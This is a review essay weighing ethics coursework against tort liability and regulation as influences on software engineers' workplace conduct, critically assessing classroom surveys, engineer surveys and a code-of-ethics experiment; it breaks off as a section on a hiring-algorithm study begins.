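# Ethics education, liability law and the conduct of software engineers at work

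## What is being compared, and why do people disagree?

Software engineers make decisions that affect the safety, privacy and fair treatment of the people who use their products. Universities try to improve those decisions through ethics coursework, which teaches professional or social responsibility within a degree, either as a separate course or inside technical ones. Legislatures and courts can try to improve them by forbidding certain conduct and by imposing liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, describe a growing push for more and better ethics teaching in computer science, based on the assumption that better training will lead to more ethical behaviour. Critics doubt that this teaching changes conduct much once graduates are working under managers and deadlines.

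The dispute took its current form in 2018, after news broke in March that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had collected millions of Facebook users' personal data without their consent and used it for political purposes. Yonatan Zunger, a former Google engineer, wrote in The Boston Globe that computer science faced an ethics crisis, and many universities hurried to launch new ethics courses. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who teaches an ethics course himself, thought they had misread the problem.

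### The case for law

Vardi, in *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* (2019), compares computing with the car. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, but the fatality rate has been falling for a century. Vardi credits safer cars, safer roads, driver licensing and drunk-driving laws, not ethics training for drivers, and thinks internet companies need the same approach. Many of these companies depend on targeted advertising and so have to collect personal data, a business model that the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff called "surveillance capitalism". Vardi links that model directly to Cambridge Analytica. Because the model is enormously profitable and legal in many countries, Vardi thinks it unreasonable to expect a for-profit company to drop it over ethical qualms, and argues that people who find it offensive should change the law.

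He concedes that public policy "cannot be divorced from ethics". Countries ban the trade in human organs, for example, because people find it repugnant, but it takes law to enforce the ban. In an article for general readers in The Conversation, he asks for regulation in addition to ethics education and market competition, and the rules he suggests are modest. Companies would have to write their terms in plain language and disclose data breaches quickly, and software that makes judicial decisions would have to pass an independent audit before use.

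The car analogy is loose because software engineers are more like the people who design cars than the people who drive them. Vardi's list includes safer vehicles, which somebody had to design. Licensing also involves teaching, since learner drivers study the rules of the road and take a test on them. The argument about business models is stronger, but it applies mainly to harm that a company makes money from. A junior engineer cannot abolish targeted advertising, even with excellent judgement. The argument has much less force against harm that nobody at the company intended or profits from, such as a web form that blind people cannot fill in.

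Some critics go further and suspect that talk of ethics hinders legislation. Lecture slides from the Topos Institute (2022) quote Ben Wagner's 2018 remark that much of the ethics debate seems to offer an "easy alternative to government regulation". If so, courses could do harm even if they teach students something useful, because legislators might take them as a sign that the industry is already handling the problem. Supporting this claim would require evidence about how legislators respond to such courses.

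Vardi has since changed his mind about whether there is an ethics crisis. In *How To Be An Ethical Technologist* (2023), he wrote that profits drive corporations and that we should expect ethical behaviour from people instead. By December 2024, in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, he still wanted laws but also saw an ethics crisis, because workers at the large technology companies did not seem to be asking whether their employers served the public good. He says, for example, that many Uber employees knew of the company's misconduct under its founder Travis Kalanick and stayed. He explains the workers' silence as Upton Sinclair did: it is hard to get people to understand something when their salary depends on not understanding it. Because this explanation is about incentives, it supports the case for ethics coursework less than one might expect.

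Two readers commented below the column. One said it was unfair to blame individual workers because they have limited power to change anything and would face similar pressures in other industries. The other, who had spent 17 years at Google before moving to Meta, reported finding jobs there that dealt directly with user safety and legal compliance, but said they were not the easiest route to promotion.

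### The case for teaching

Advocates of teaching usually have smaller decisions in mind than the choice of a business model. In *Embedded EthiCS*, Grosz and colleagues (2019) describe a Harvard programme that adds short ethics modules to ordinary computer science courses, an approach now known as embedded ethics. While teaching electives on privacy and on intelligent systems, they had noticed that even students who cared a good deal about ethics lost sight of it once a technical problem absorbed them. The programme therefore raises ethics repeatedly, across many courses. For each course, a doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy works with the regular teacher to prepare one or two class meetings and an assignment on an ethical problem that the technical material raises. The pilot covered 14 courses over three semesters in 2017 and 2018.

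The modules are quite concrete. In a programming languages course, students who had learned to verify that a program meets its specification then discussed ethical specifications, as opposed to legal or technical ones. A machine learning class had to design a hiring algorithm that would reduce disparate impact, which means worse outcomes for one group whether or not anyone intends them. Students of interface design played developers deciding whether to rebuild a website, possibly in their own free time, so that disabled people could use it.

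A law can require accessible websites or forbid discriminatory hiring, but someone still has to choose the training data, the default settings and the wording of the consent screen, and lawmakers don't foresee most of those choices. The philosopher James Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), called this gap a "policy vacuum". People can program computers to do almost any task that breaks down into logical steps, so they keep gaining new options for which rules are missing or inadequate. Sometimes the concepts are missing too. Before lawmakers could decide how to protect computer programs, they had to decide whether a program was more like a text, which copyright covers, or a process, which patents cover. Moor's remedy is to write policies for society as well as for individuals, so his argument does not in itself favour ethics courses over law. But writing policies takes time, and engineers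 keep making choices in the meantime.

Advocates add that an engineer has to recognise an ethical issue before doing anything about it. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* (2026) treats this recognition as a prerequisite for ethical reasoning and as a separate ability from judging what to do. In *What Our Tech Ethics Crisis Says About the State of Computer Science Education* (2018), the technology ethics researcher Casey Fiesler illustrates the lack of this recognition with a computer scientist who was asked about the unintended side effects of an algorithm for identifying gang crimes and replied, "I'm just an engineer." Fiesler partly blames the usual practice of teaching ethics in a single class near the end of the degree, which makes ethics look like somebody else's speciality.

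Grosz and colleagues hypothesize that repeated exposure will turn ethical thinking into a habit at work. They do not claim to have shown that their approach changes conduct, and they say they want to follow students into their careers to test the hypothesis.

### The legal terms

"Law" covers several tools that put pressure on companies in different ways. A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue. Negligence, a common example, is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a negligence claimant in the United States normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises and that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. Strict product liability applies regardless of how much care the seller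 took. The claimant has to show that a commercial seller sold a product that was already defective and that the defect caused the injury, so a manufacturer that tested thoroughly can still have to pay. Employers may also have to pay for torts that their staff commit in the course of their work, including an engineer's negligence. People disagree about how well software fits these categories.

Regulation sets requirements in advance, such as a safety feature that every car must have, and an agency can penalise a company for ignoring them before anyone gets hurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*, the state brings a criminal case and punishes the offender, while a tort claim is typically a private dispute that ends in damages or an order to stop.

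All of these can deter harmful conduct, meaning that people or companies do less of it because they expect a penalty. Suppose a company could spend $100,000 to remove a one-in-five chance of doing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000, so the repair is worth making, and a company that expects to pay for all the harm it does will make it. But if only a quarter of that harm ever leads to compensation, the company expects to pay just $50,000 and saves money by leaving the defect alone.

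### How each remedy would have to work

For a lesson to make a product safer, a student has to learn something and then, perhaps years later, notice that a design raises an ethical problem, judge what to do about it, speak up, and get the product changed. Much of this sequence matches the psychologist James Rest's model, which *A Holistic Approach to Quantum Ethics Education* (2023) summarises. In this model, ethical behaviour requires all four of sensitivity (seeing that a situation has a moral side), judgement (working out the right action), motivation (putting moral values ahead of other considerations) and implementation (having the skill and self-control to follow through). Ethics teaching has mostly concentrated on judgement, because it is the easiest to influence and measure.

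*The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (2024) cites a study by You and Bebeau that tested students on each component and found that those who were good at one did not tend to be good at the others. A course could therefore improve students' judgement without making them more likely to notice a problem at work or raise it. Even an engineer with all four abilities usually needs a manager's agreement to change a product. *An Integrative Review of Engineering Ethics Education at Delft University of Technology* (2026) reports that instructors there expect students to understand that corporate policies beyond their control may constrain them.

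Liability affects the product by a different route. Somebody suffers harm and brings a claim, a court awards damages or the company settles, the company bears the cost, and managers then change their instructions to engineers, for instance by ordering more testing or a later release. This can fail at the first step, because people may not know that software has harmed them. Moor describes a bank programmer who had a computer send the fractions of a cent left over from rounding interest to his own account, a theft few customers would ever notice. Suing is also expensive, and people decide whether to sue by weighing their own costs and benefits. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* stresses that these private incentives generally differ from what would be best for society. After a judgment, an insurer may cover the bill, a statute may cap it, or the company may be judgment-proof,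 meaning it has too few assets to pay. A company that does pay may rewrite its contracts and leave its code unchanged. Regulators and prosecutors can act without waiting for a victim to sue, but they must first find the violation.

Both routes are long, but liability can reach further. A company that fears a lawsuit may improve its product without ever facing one, and so may its competitors, while a lesson reaches only the people who attend it. Fiesler points out that many of the main figures around Cambridge Analytica might never have taken a computer science ethics class: Aleksandr Kogan, who built the app that gathered the data, was a psychology researcher; Christopher Wylie, the whistleblower, was a self-taught data scientist; and Mark Zuckerberg left Harvard without a degree. Teaching has the advantage in timing, because a lawsuit can begin only after an injury, which an engineer who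 catches the problem at the design stage can prevent.

### How to grade the evidence

Studies of ethics education or liability law can measure outcomes close to the final product or far from it. The scale below runs from the most distant outcome to the one people ultimately care about.

| Type of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Attitudes | Students rate how important ethics is to computing |
| Answers to hypothetical cases | Students say whether they would ship software with possible bugs to meet a deadline |
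| Self-reported action | Engineers recall whether they raised a concern last year |
| Observed conduct | Company records show who reported a defect, or inspectors count violations |
| Harm prevented | Injuries fall compared with those from similar products |

Most research on coursework falls near the top of this table. Abdalla and colleagues write that most courses rely on surveys of students' satisfaction and awareness, and that only a few studies have observed students applying what they learned in real situations. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), for instance, reports a modest correlation between having had ethics training and valuing it. Abdalla and colleagues go further by asking 129 students and recent graduates which companies they had applied to and comparing the answers with the respondents' stated concerns, but the answers are still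 self-reported.

How far to trust a study also depends on how well it isolates cause and effect. The fall in road deaths that Vardi cites belongs in the bottom row, but so much changed over a century of motoring that nobody can tell how much any one law contributed. A randomised trial of an ethics module can isolate cause and effect very well but measure only attitudes. The most useful evidence combines an outcome low in the table with a credible comparison group. Sometimes a natural experiment provides that group, when a change in rules or timing exposes similar groups to different conditions without a researcher assigning them.

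Comparing ethics education directly with liability law is even harder. Researchers studying teaching follow students and engineers because teaching acts on individuals, while those studying liability tend to count claims, products and injuries because liability acts mostly on firms. No study appears to compare the two, so any comparison has to examine separately each step by which teaching or liability might affect engineers' conduct.

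Most of the studies also date from before AI agents wrote much of the code. They assume that engineers make design choices while writing the code themselves. An engineer who instructs an agent and reviews the results may have fewer chances to notice a problem, or may have them at a different stage, and we cannot tell which from the older findings.

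## What do ethics courses change in students and in working engineers?

Universities teach computing ethics either as a separate course or, as at Harvard, as short modules inside technical courses. ABET, which accredits engineering and computing degrees in the United States, expects engineering graduates to be able to "recognize ethical and professional responsibilities in engineering situations". The broader goal in CS2023, a set of curriculum guidelines that the main computing societies endorse, is for students to understand how society and computer science influence each other and where they themselves fit in.

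It is hard to say how many students get this teaching. Abdalla and colleagues cite one survey in which 38% of institutions taught computer ethics as a separate course, and another in which only a third of universities required an ethics course. Departments may also count teaching that outsiders can't easily check. In *How to Become an Ethical Engineer*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a journalism student at Auburn University asks why aerospace students there do not have to take an ethics course. The head of department replies that all of Auburn's engineering classes cover ethics, so students do not need a separate one.

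Abdalla and colleagues cite a review of syllabuses by Casey Fiesler and two co-authors, which found that most courses taught students to recognise ethical issues, assess them and argue about them (sensitivity and judgement, in Rest's terms). Fewer courses seem to prepare students for what comes after they reach a judgement. When Abdalla and colleagues looked at syllabuses from six universities, only one explicitly treated students as future workers with responsibilities of their own.

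### In the classroom

The most common evidence is a questionnaire at the end of a lesson. In every course of the Harvard pilot, over 80% of students agreed that the *Embedded EthiCS* sessions were interesting, and in all but two classes more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computing courses. These results help a department decide whether to continue and should reassure teachers who expect computing students to resent the subject, but students can enjoy a class without changing because of it.

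A University of Toronto team whose assessment work is led by Diane Horton published a better test in 2022. They added two ethics modules to a programming course for students planning to major in computer science, and used a similar course without the modules as a comparison group. The modules covered contact tracing during COVID-19, which sets privacy against public health and uses the kind of algorithms the students were learning. Students had to argue for an assigned party, such as a health professional or someone who put privacy first. A short piece of writing counted for 1% of the course grade.

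Somerset's *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'* reports how students with and without ethics modules answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them. The maximum total was 42. The average rose from 28.1 to 32.4 among the 217 students with modules, but only from 27.9 to 28.2 among the 624 without them. The difference is about 0.6 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average), which is a large effect for two modules.

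The team did not assign students to the two courses at random. The comparison group had more women (38% against 24%) and more students who were the first in their family to go to university. Since the groups started with nearly the same scores, these differences probably explain little of the gap. The scale is a bigger worry, because students rated their own interest and confidence soon after their university had shown them that it considers ethics important. Some may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted (social desirability bias). Others may have become more confident without getting better at spotting problems. Somerset lists a test of that skill, using specific scenarios, as future work.

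The Toronto team's 2023 follow-up tested whether more modules would do more good. As Abdalla and colleagues summarise it, a first module brought the same benefit as before, but several modules in one term did not raise students' confidence any further. Scores fell between terms, and another module in a later term restored them to their earlier level. For departments with little class time to spare, the researchers suggest in an abstract on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page that "a modest number of periodic exposures" over a degree may be enough to keep attitudes positive.

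This result fits poorly with Grosz and colleagues' hypothesis that repetition turns ethical thinking into a habit, because a habit should last through a few months without lessons. Scores that fall between terms and recover after the next module may mostly reflect how recently students discussed ethics in class, and an engineer ten years into a career hasn't done so for a long time. The scale may miss a more lasting effect, since a student whose enthusiasm has faded might still remember to ask whom a design could hurt.

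*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, by Kopec, Magnani and colleagues at Northeastern University, looked at what students believe about design. It studied modules taught in five courses in autumn 2021, none longer than two class periods. In the artificial intelligence course, students discussed whom a self-driving car should hit if it cannot avoid hitting somebody, then listed the people such cars would affect and where their interests conflicted. A second session covered how bias gets into automated decisions, for example through training data that reflect past injustice. For homework, students spent about an hour analysing the values at stake in one application of AI.

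Kopec and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select only the favorable results afterwards. Students rated their agreement with four statements before and after the module. They also rated a fifth statement, about their own past, whose truth the module could not affect.

| Statement, in paraphrase (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Before | After |
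|---|---|---|
| All technology design involves values at several points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that the law fully permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was confident that I only wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

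Agreement with the last statement should have stayed the same, but it rose by 0.08, as much as agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of their choices. When Kopec and colleagues compared each change with this one, only the first and third statements still showed a statistically significant shift. The first is close to something the instructors had just taught, so students may simply have remembered the lesson. The third shift matters for the debate over teaching and law because students became slightly less inclined to think that whatever is legal is also right.

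The module may have had less room to raise scores than these averages suggest. Before it began, 64% of students strongly agreed that designers should consider moral implications, so their scores on that question could not rise. Kopec and colleagues think a seven-point scale might have detected more change.

Afterwards, students also tended to agree that the module had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13 on average) and had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers (4.03). To check whether students were just being agreeable, the researchers asked if the module had improved their programming. The average answer was 2.58, below the midpoint, and Kopec and colleagues conclude that this kind of bias "isn't a legitimate concern". That conclusion is too strong. The check rules out students who agree with every statement, but a student who wants to please an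 ethics teacher has no reason to claim better programming skills from a class that did not teach programming.

The Northeastern study had no comparison group of students who went without the teaching, and only 189 of the 416 enrolled students completed a usable pair of surveys. Many of the others missed a survey or filled in the wrong one, so those who remained may have been unusually conscientious. The study is more persuasive about what such a programme requires. A university could probably copy it without Harvard's resources, because Northeastern has no doctoral programme in philosophy to draw on and its two instructors often worked with little help from the computer scientists whose courses they visited.

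Abdalla and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi, who gave students in a computing ethics class hypothetical choices, such as which privacy level to select for an application. On some questions a large majority chose the same answer, for example making the highest privacy setting the default. But few students referred to the ethical theories from the course or seemed to apply them. This is no great failing, since people can make good decisions without naming a theory, but it suggests that many of the students would have given the same answers without the theoretical part of the course.

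### Over a whole degree

An ethics module takes a few hours of a degree that lasts several years, and the rest of the degree may weaken students' concern for ethics. Erin Cech, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, followed 326 engineering students from four US colleges and published the results in 2014. Goldenkoff and Cech report in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* that the students became less concerned about their ethical responsibilities and the public consequences of technology as their degrees went on. Their concern did not recover after they left college.

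Cech blames the culture of engineering degrees. In *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024), a University of Michigan College of Engineering interview with Cech and the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli, Cech says students learn early that technical classes are valued more than others. Cech's interest in engineering came from having a blind grandmother and wanting to work on assistive technology, but classmates and professors found questions about access strange in a circuits class. Finelli has met the same attitude as a teacher. When a circuits class covered the conflict minerals used in capacitors, some students were very engaged, but others objected that this was not the place to learn about them. In an interview with NSPE, the US society of professional engineers, Cech proposes putting questions about public welfare into ordinary homework and tests, so that they count towards the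 grade.

Cech's study has an advantage over most of this research because it followed the same people over time, so they did not have to remember how they had felt years earlier. However, all of them were engineering students, and concern for the public might fall among students of any subject as they get closer to needing a job. The overall decline also does not show what an ethics course does, because a course could slow the decline without reversing it.

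If concern normally falls during a degree, a course that keeps it level has had an effect, but a before-and-after study without an untaught comparison group would miss it. A study with a short survey period could instead overstate a course's lasting effect. The gains at Northeastern appeared within weeks of the lesson, while the decline that Cech found took years.

In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath and colleagues compared people who had taken an ethics course with people who had not. They recruited two samples, of 474 and 464 people, through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. All lived in the United States and had some education in computer science, and more than half were still undergraduates. People in the second sample reported whether they had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism.

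People who had taken an ethics course scored higher on personal effectiveness (β = .30), which includes being able to voice one's views on ethical issues when working with others. They also scored higher on "system responsiveness" (β = .27), the belief that workplaces have ways of handling ethical concerns and respond when employees raise them. But they scored higher on techno-solutionism too (β = .17), a faith in technical fixes that includes the belief that large enough datasets can overcome any bias in how people collected them.

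β (beta) is the strength of a relationship after the researchers have adjusted for other differences between people, here age, gender, ethnicity and whether they were students. Zero means that knowing whether somebody took a course does not help predict their score, and values closer to 1 mean it helps a lot. A β of .30 is moderate. Very roughly, course-taking accounts for a tenth of the variation in people's scores on personal effectiveness and about 3% of the variation in their scores on techno-solutionism.

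Only the first of these three differences is plainly what teachers want. Believing that employers respond to concerns might encourage an engineer to speak up, but the belief could also be mistaken. Padiyath and colleagues worry that courses may inadvertently present ethical challenges as technical problems with technical solutions. They also suggest that some people may just be optimistic. Respondents with more faith in technology also tended to have more faith in themselves and in employers.

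The survey cannot show that the courses caused any of this. Some people choose an ethics course because they already feel confident discussing the subject, and nobody measured their confidence beforehand. The yes-or-no question also groups very different courses together, and it may miss people who only had embedded modules.

Padiyath and colleagues also asked respondents to report their own conduct. Among the 132 respondents in their analysis who had met an ethical concern at work, those who had acted on it scored higher on personal effectiveness (β = .16) and system responsiveness (β = .21). Courses could therefore affect conduct at work by making people more confident and so more likely to act. But even if both links were causal, the combined effect would be weak, at about .05 (.30 × .16) through personal effectiveness and about .06 through system responsiveness. The second link may also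 run in the opposite direction, because someone who raised a concern and got a good response is likely to feel more effective afterwards.

The examples of "acting" that the researchers gave respondents ranged from discussing a concern with colleagues to refusing to work on a project or telling people outside the organisation. Someone who had only discussed a concern with a colleague could therefore have answered yes.

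### On placements and in jobs

The Toronto team also followed its students into work placements. *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (Horton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own, whether students recognised ethical issues better at work, and whether they thought the modules had helped them deal with those issues. The paper concludes that modules "can indeed have this kind of positive impact", but that the question needs further assessment.

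Horton sounded more certain in a University of Toronto news article, saying there is evidence that students are "better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work". The article describes Malaikah Hussain, who took an ethics module in first year, chose further courses on the subject and, during an internship, organised an event about the ethics of electronic waste and the life cycle of the company's technology. Her event is an example of conduct at work, which most studies lack. But she is one student, whom the university chose to feature, and the event may not have changed any product.

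Students who are asked whether a lesson helped may say yes out of politeness, especially if the people running the study also run the teaching. They must also guess what they would have done without the module. Horton and colleagues' most informative question is the one about recognising issues at work, provided that the answers are compared with those of similar students who had no modules. Even then, a student who reports more issues may be quicker to call something an ethical issue, or may have had a more troubling placement.

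The widest evidence on practising engineers comes from *Learning to prioritize the public good* (Cech and Finelli, 2024), a survey of a representative sample of US engineers from all fields, not just software. It asked whether they had ever been trained in their responsibilities for public welfare and, if so, where. Engineers who had received this training in engineering classes were more likely to understand their duty to protect public health and safety, to have noticed ethical issues at work, and to have acted on an issue that concerned them. Training at work, through professional societies or elsewhere in college made comparatively little difference.

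Goldenkoff and Cech describe a survey of over 500 engineers in which those with formal ethics training at school were 30% more likely than those without to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have taken action. These are the most encouraging figures in the literature on coursework because they concern what people did in their jobs, in many cases years after the teaching.

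Goldenkoff and Cech do not say whether the 52% compares all engineers or only those who had noticed an issue. The difference matters because people rarely act on a problem they haven't noticed. Suppose that 20 out of 100 untrained engineers notice an issue and 10 of those 20 act. Of 100 trained engineers, 26 would notice one. If the 52% covers all engineers, about 15 of the trained group would act. That is 58% of those who noticed, against 50% in the untrained group, so training would have increased noticing more than it increased action among those who noticed. If the 52% covers only those who noticed, about 20 of the trained engineers would act, twice as many as in the untrained group.

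Either way, the figures depend on memory. An engineer who once faced a safety problem may well remember a lecture on such problems, while a colleague who heard the same lecture but never needed it has forgotten. Training would then appear to lead to action even if it had no effect. Self-selection could produce the same pattern, since students who care about the public's welfare are more likely to choose classes that discuss it and to pay attention in them. People who want to look responsible may also exaggerate both their training and their actions.

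A good reply to these objections is that training at work showed a much weaker association than engineering classes did. Engineers could misremember or exaggerate their training just as easily, so the two associations should be similar if faulty memory or a wish to look good explained everything. The difference makes the result for engineering classes more credible, but it doesn't deal with self-selection, which probably works differently in the two settings. Students have some choice over their classes, whereas an employer may send everybody on the same training day.

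The content of workplace training could also explain the difference. In the interview for the University of Michigan College of Engineering, Cech points out that companies have reasons not to offer training that leads engineers to question the work. Many engineers don't belong to a professional society or choose not to take its training, which limits what a survey can show about those societies. Cech also argues that including public welfare in courses for the major sends students a "powerful signal" that it matters to their performance at work. If so, teaching it in an algorithms class might do more than teaching it in a separate course, but the survey did not compare the two.

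Only about a third of the engineers in the sample had received ethics training in their undergraduate engineering programmes, and nearly a third had never received any. Over a quarter had encountered an ethical problem at work that concerned them, and 17% had met one serious enough to make them think about leaving.

In an earlier survey of 120 US engineers, whose abstract appears alongside that of *Learning to prioritize the public good*, researchers gave each engineer one of four ethical dilemmas at random. Engineers who recalled training as undergraduates were less likely to call the dilemma irrelevant to their work, to feel uncomfortable about reporting it, or to think that colleagues might respect them less if they did. The researchers did not randomise who received training, so the same doubts about memory and self-selection apply. But fear of losing colleagues' respect is a plausible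 reason for staying silent, and a course could try to address it.

Cech and Finelli have since designed such a course, a seven-week class at Michigan described in *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (2025). Students spend two weeks on engineers' responsibilities, two on what stops engineers from meeting them, and two on how to intervene. They compare the ethics statements of companies such as Google and Palantir with a professional code, write an opinion article about a technology that worries them, and plan how they would blow the whistle in several invented cases. They also learn about the personal risks of whistleblowing and about legal protections. Of the courses in this section, this one comes closest to teaching all the steps between seeing a problem and getting something done about it.

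Sixteen students took the pilot in autumn 2024, most of them master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. By the end, they were significantly more worried about how advancing technology affects Americans' privacy and security. They also agreed more strongly that they wanted a career that helps people. One student wrote that they had thought engineers could do little about public welfare, but now saw them as watchdogs for harmful technology.

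The class was an elective, and Cech and Finelli suggest that their results are therefore conservative, because the students probably already cared more than average and had less room to improve. But the results could equally be too optimistic, because people who choose a class on whistleblowing may be unusually receptive to it, and students who had to attend might resist, as some did when Finelli brought up conflict minerals. The pilot had 16 students and no comparison group, so it cannot show which is right. It also ended before the students could use what they had learned.

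### When students choose an employer

Abdalla and colleagues asked 129 job-seekers from Canada and the United States to rank six considerations in choosing a job, a decision students face before they graduate. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31 (1 is the most important). Professional development opportunities, work-life balance and location followed close together, and then workplace culture. Ethical concerns came last, with an average rank of 5.01.

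These students had been taught ethics. Abdalla and colleagues checked the degree requirements of the universities that supplied about 83% of respondents. Of these universities, 56% had a compulsory stand-alone ethics course, and all but one of the rest taught ethics in compulsory modules.

Most of the detailed results concern the 90 respondents who were in their final year or had recently graduated. Of these, 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Some students had applied to companies whose activities conflicted with their stated objections, such as a student who objected to military uses of their work but had applied to a company with military contracts. The survey described the conflict to these students and asked for their thoughts. Only 55% of them said the information made them less likely to apply for jobs at the company.

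Their explanations varied with the issue. Students who worried about privacy often said that the salary and the name on their CV mattered more. Those who worried about military work tended to say it depended on what their own team would do. Students concerned about exploitative working conditions often thought they would never find a job if they ruled out every company involved. Others argued that somebody else would do the work anyway, or that managers and legislators were responsible. Several Canadians sounded desperate for any job, which is understandable given Canada's youth unemployment rate of 14.5%.

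Ethics came last even though respondents who wanted to look good would have ranked it higher, which strengthens the finding. The researchers also described the survey as a study of job preferences and asked about companies before ethical concerns, so that students would have less reason to change their answers to look good. Recall is a minor problem because the students' job searches were recent or still under way. However, the sample was small and was recruited through emails to departments and posts on university forums, so the percentages may not hold for computing students in general.

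The main gap is the lack of a comparison group of students who had not been taught ethics. Ethics might have ranked just as low without any teaching, or the teaching might have raised it from an even lower position. Abdalla and colleagues point to one pattern that could reflect teaching. In Fiesler's review of syllabuses, just over half of the courses covered privacy and surveillance but none covered military uses of technology, and 48% of the job-seekers had no concern about military use of their work. But Abdalla and colleagues also cite research in which working software engineers were at least as concerned about military uses as about privacy, so something other than the syllabus must have shaped those engineers' views.

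Abdalla and colleagues also conclude that students overestimate how apathetic their field is. On privacy, 22% of respondents were strongly concerned themselves, but only 1% thought strong concern best described their field. This gap does not prove that anyone was mistaken, because a view that 22% of people hold is not the typical one. Asking students to estimate what share of their peers are strongly concerned would test the conclusion better. If they guess too low, telling them the true figure might make some more willing to speak up.

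A low ranking also doesn't establish how these students will behave at work. Someone can put pay ahead of ethics when comparing two offers and still object to a misleading consent screen, particularly if they lose nothing by objecting. Applying to Google or Amazon doesn't show that a student ignored what a course taught, since a thoughtful person might expect to do more good inside a large company than outside it. The survey is most relevant to Vardi's complaint about workers who take the salary and don't ask whether their employer serves the public good, and it offers little evidence about the smaller design decisions that embedded modules aim to improve.

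## What do experiments show about ethics instruction and conduct?

Engineers who remember ethics training are more likely to say they acted on a concern at work, but they may have cared more about the public before the training. Researchers can adjust for age or gender, but not for a trait that nobody measured.

Random assignment avoids this problem. When a coin toss decides who gets a lesson, conscientious people are equally likely to end up in either group, as are people with any other trait. The groups will still differ a little by chance, but these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance would plausibly produce. A larger gap is evidence that the lesson had an effect.

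Few universities would randomly assign students to take an ethics course, let alone follow both groups into their careers. A natural experiment can sometimes substitute for random assignment. For example, if a profession cuts the ethics questions from its entrance exam on 1 January, people who pass in December and people who pass in February will have studied different things, for reasons that have little to do with their characters. Researchers still have to argue that the two groups were otherwise alike, which random assignment would have ensured on average.

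Few studies of ethics instruction measure what people do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities. The results suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but there was too little research to support a conclusion.

### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes a code of ethics meant to guide decisions at work. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it changes those decisions. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half,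 chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes (short invented cases) by choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". Most of the cases came from questions that programmers had posted on the website Stack Exchange, on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. In one case, a developer could either copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. People who had seen the code did not answer significantly differently from those who had not on any of the 11 vignettes.

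The study found no significant effect, but it could have missed a moderate one. With 49 professionals who saw the code and 56 who did not, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference on a given vignette only if that difference was about 27 percentage points or more, for example if 77% instead of 50% chose one of the actions. For the students, the figure was about 35 points. McNamara and colleagues also used a stricter significance threshold because they were running 11 tests, any of which might look significant by luck. The largest gap among the professionals was on a question about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code and 50% of those who did not chose the same action. That gap might have looked convincing on its own, but as the largest of 11 it could well be due to luck.

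Combining the students and professionals gives a slightly more precise estimate. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software kept a diesel car's pollution within legal limits only when it detected an official test. Of the 78 participants who saw the code of ethics, 26 (33%) said they would write test-evading software, compared with 28 of the 90 (31%) who did not see it. Allowing for chance, the code might have lowered the share by as much as 12 percentage points or raised it by as much as 16, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

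Reading a code of ethics for a few minutes is a much weaker treatment than a course, in which students argue about cases, get feedback and return to the subject over several weeks. The comparison group had also read that their employer valued ethics, which further reduced the contrast between the groups. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that handing out a code changes much, but little reason to doubt the effect of teaching.

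McNamara and colleagues included the Volkswagen case partly to test whether knowing about a real scandal changes people's decisions. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal when asked whether they had recognised any news stories had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not control which students knew about the scandal, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If knowing the story did matter, it is not clear whether students were thinking of the people who breathed the fumes or of the roughly $30 billion that the scandal had cost Volkswagen by 2017. If they were thinking of the money, the story may have influenced them partly by teaching them about legal consequences rather than ethics.

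### Building a hiring algorithm

Answers to vignettes are only statements of intent. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined software that engineers had built, so it is the closest of these experiments to a software engineer's work.

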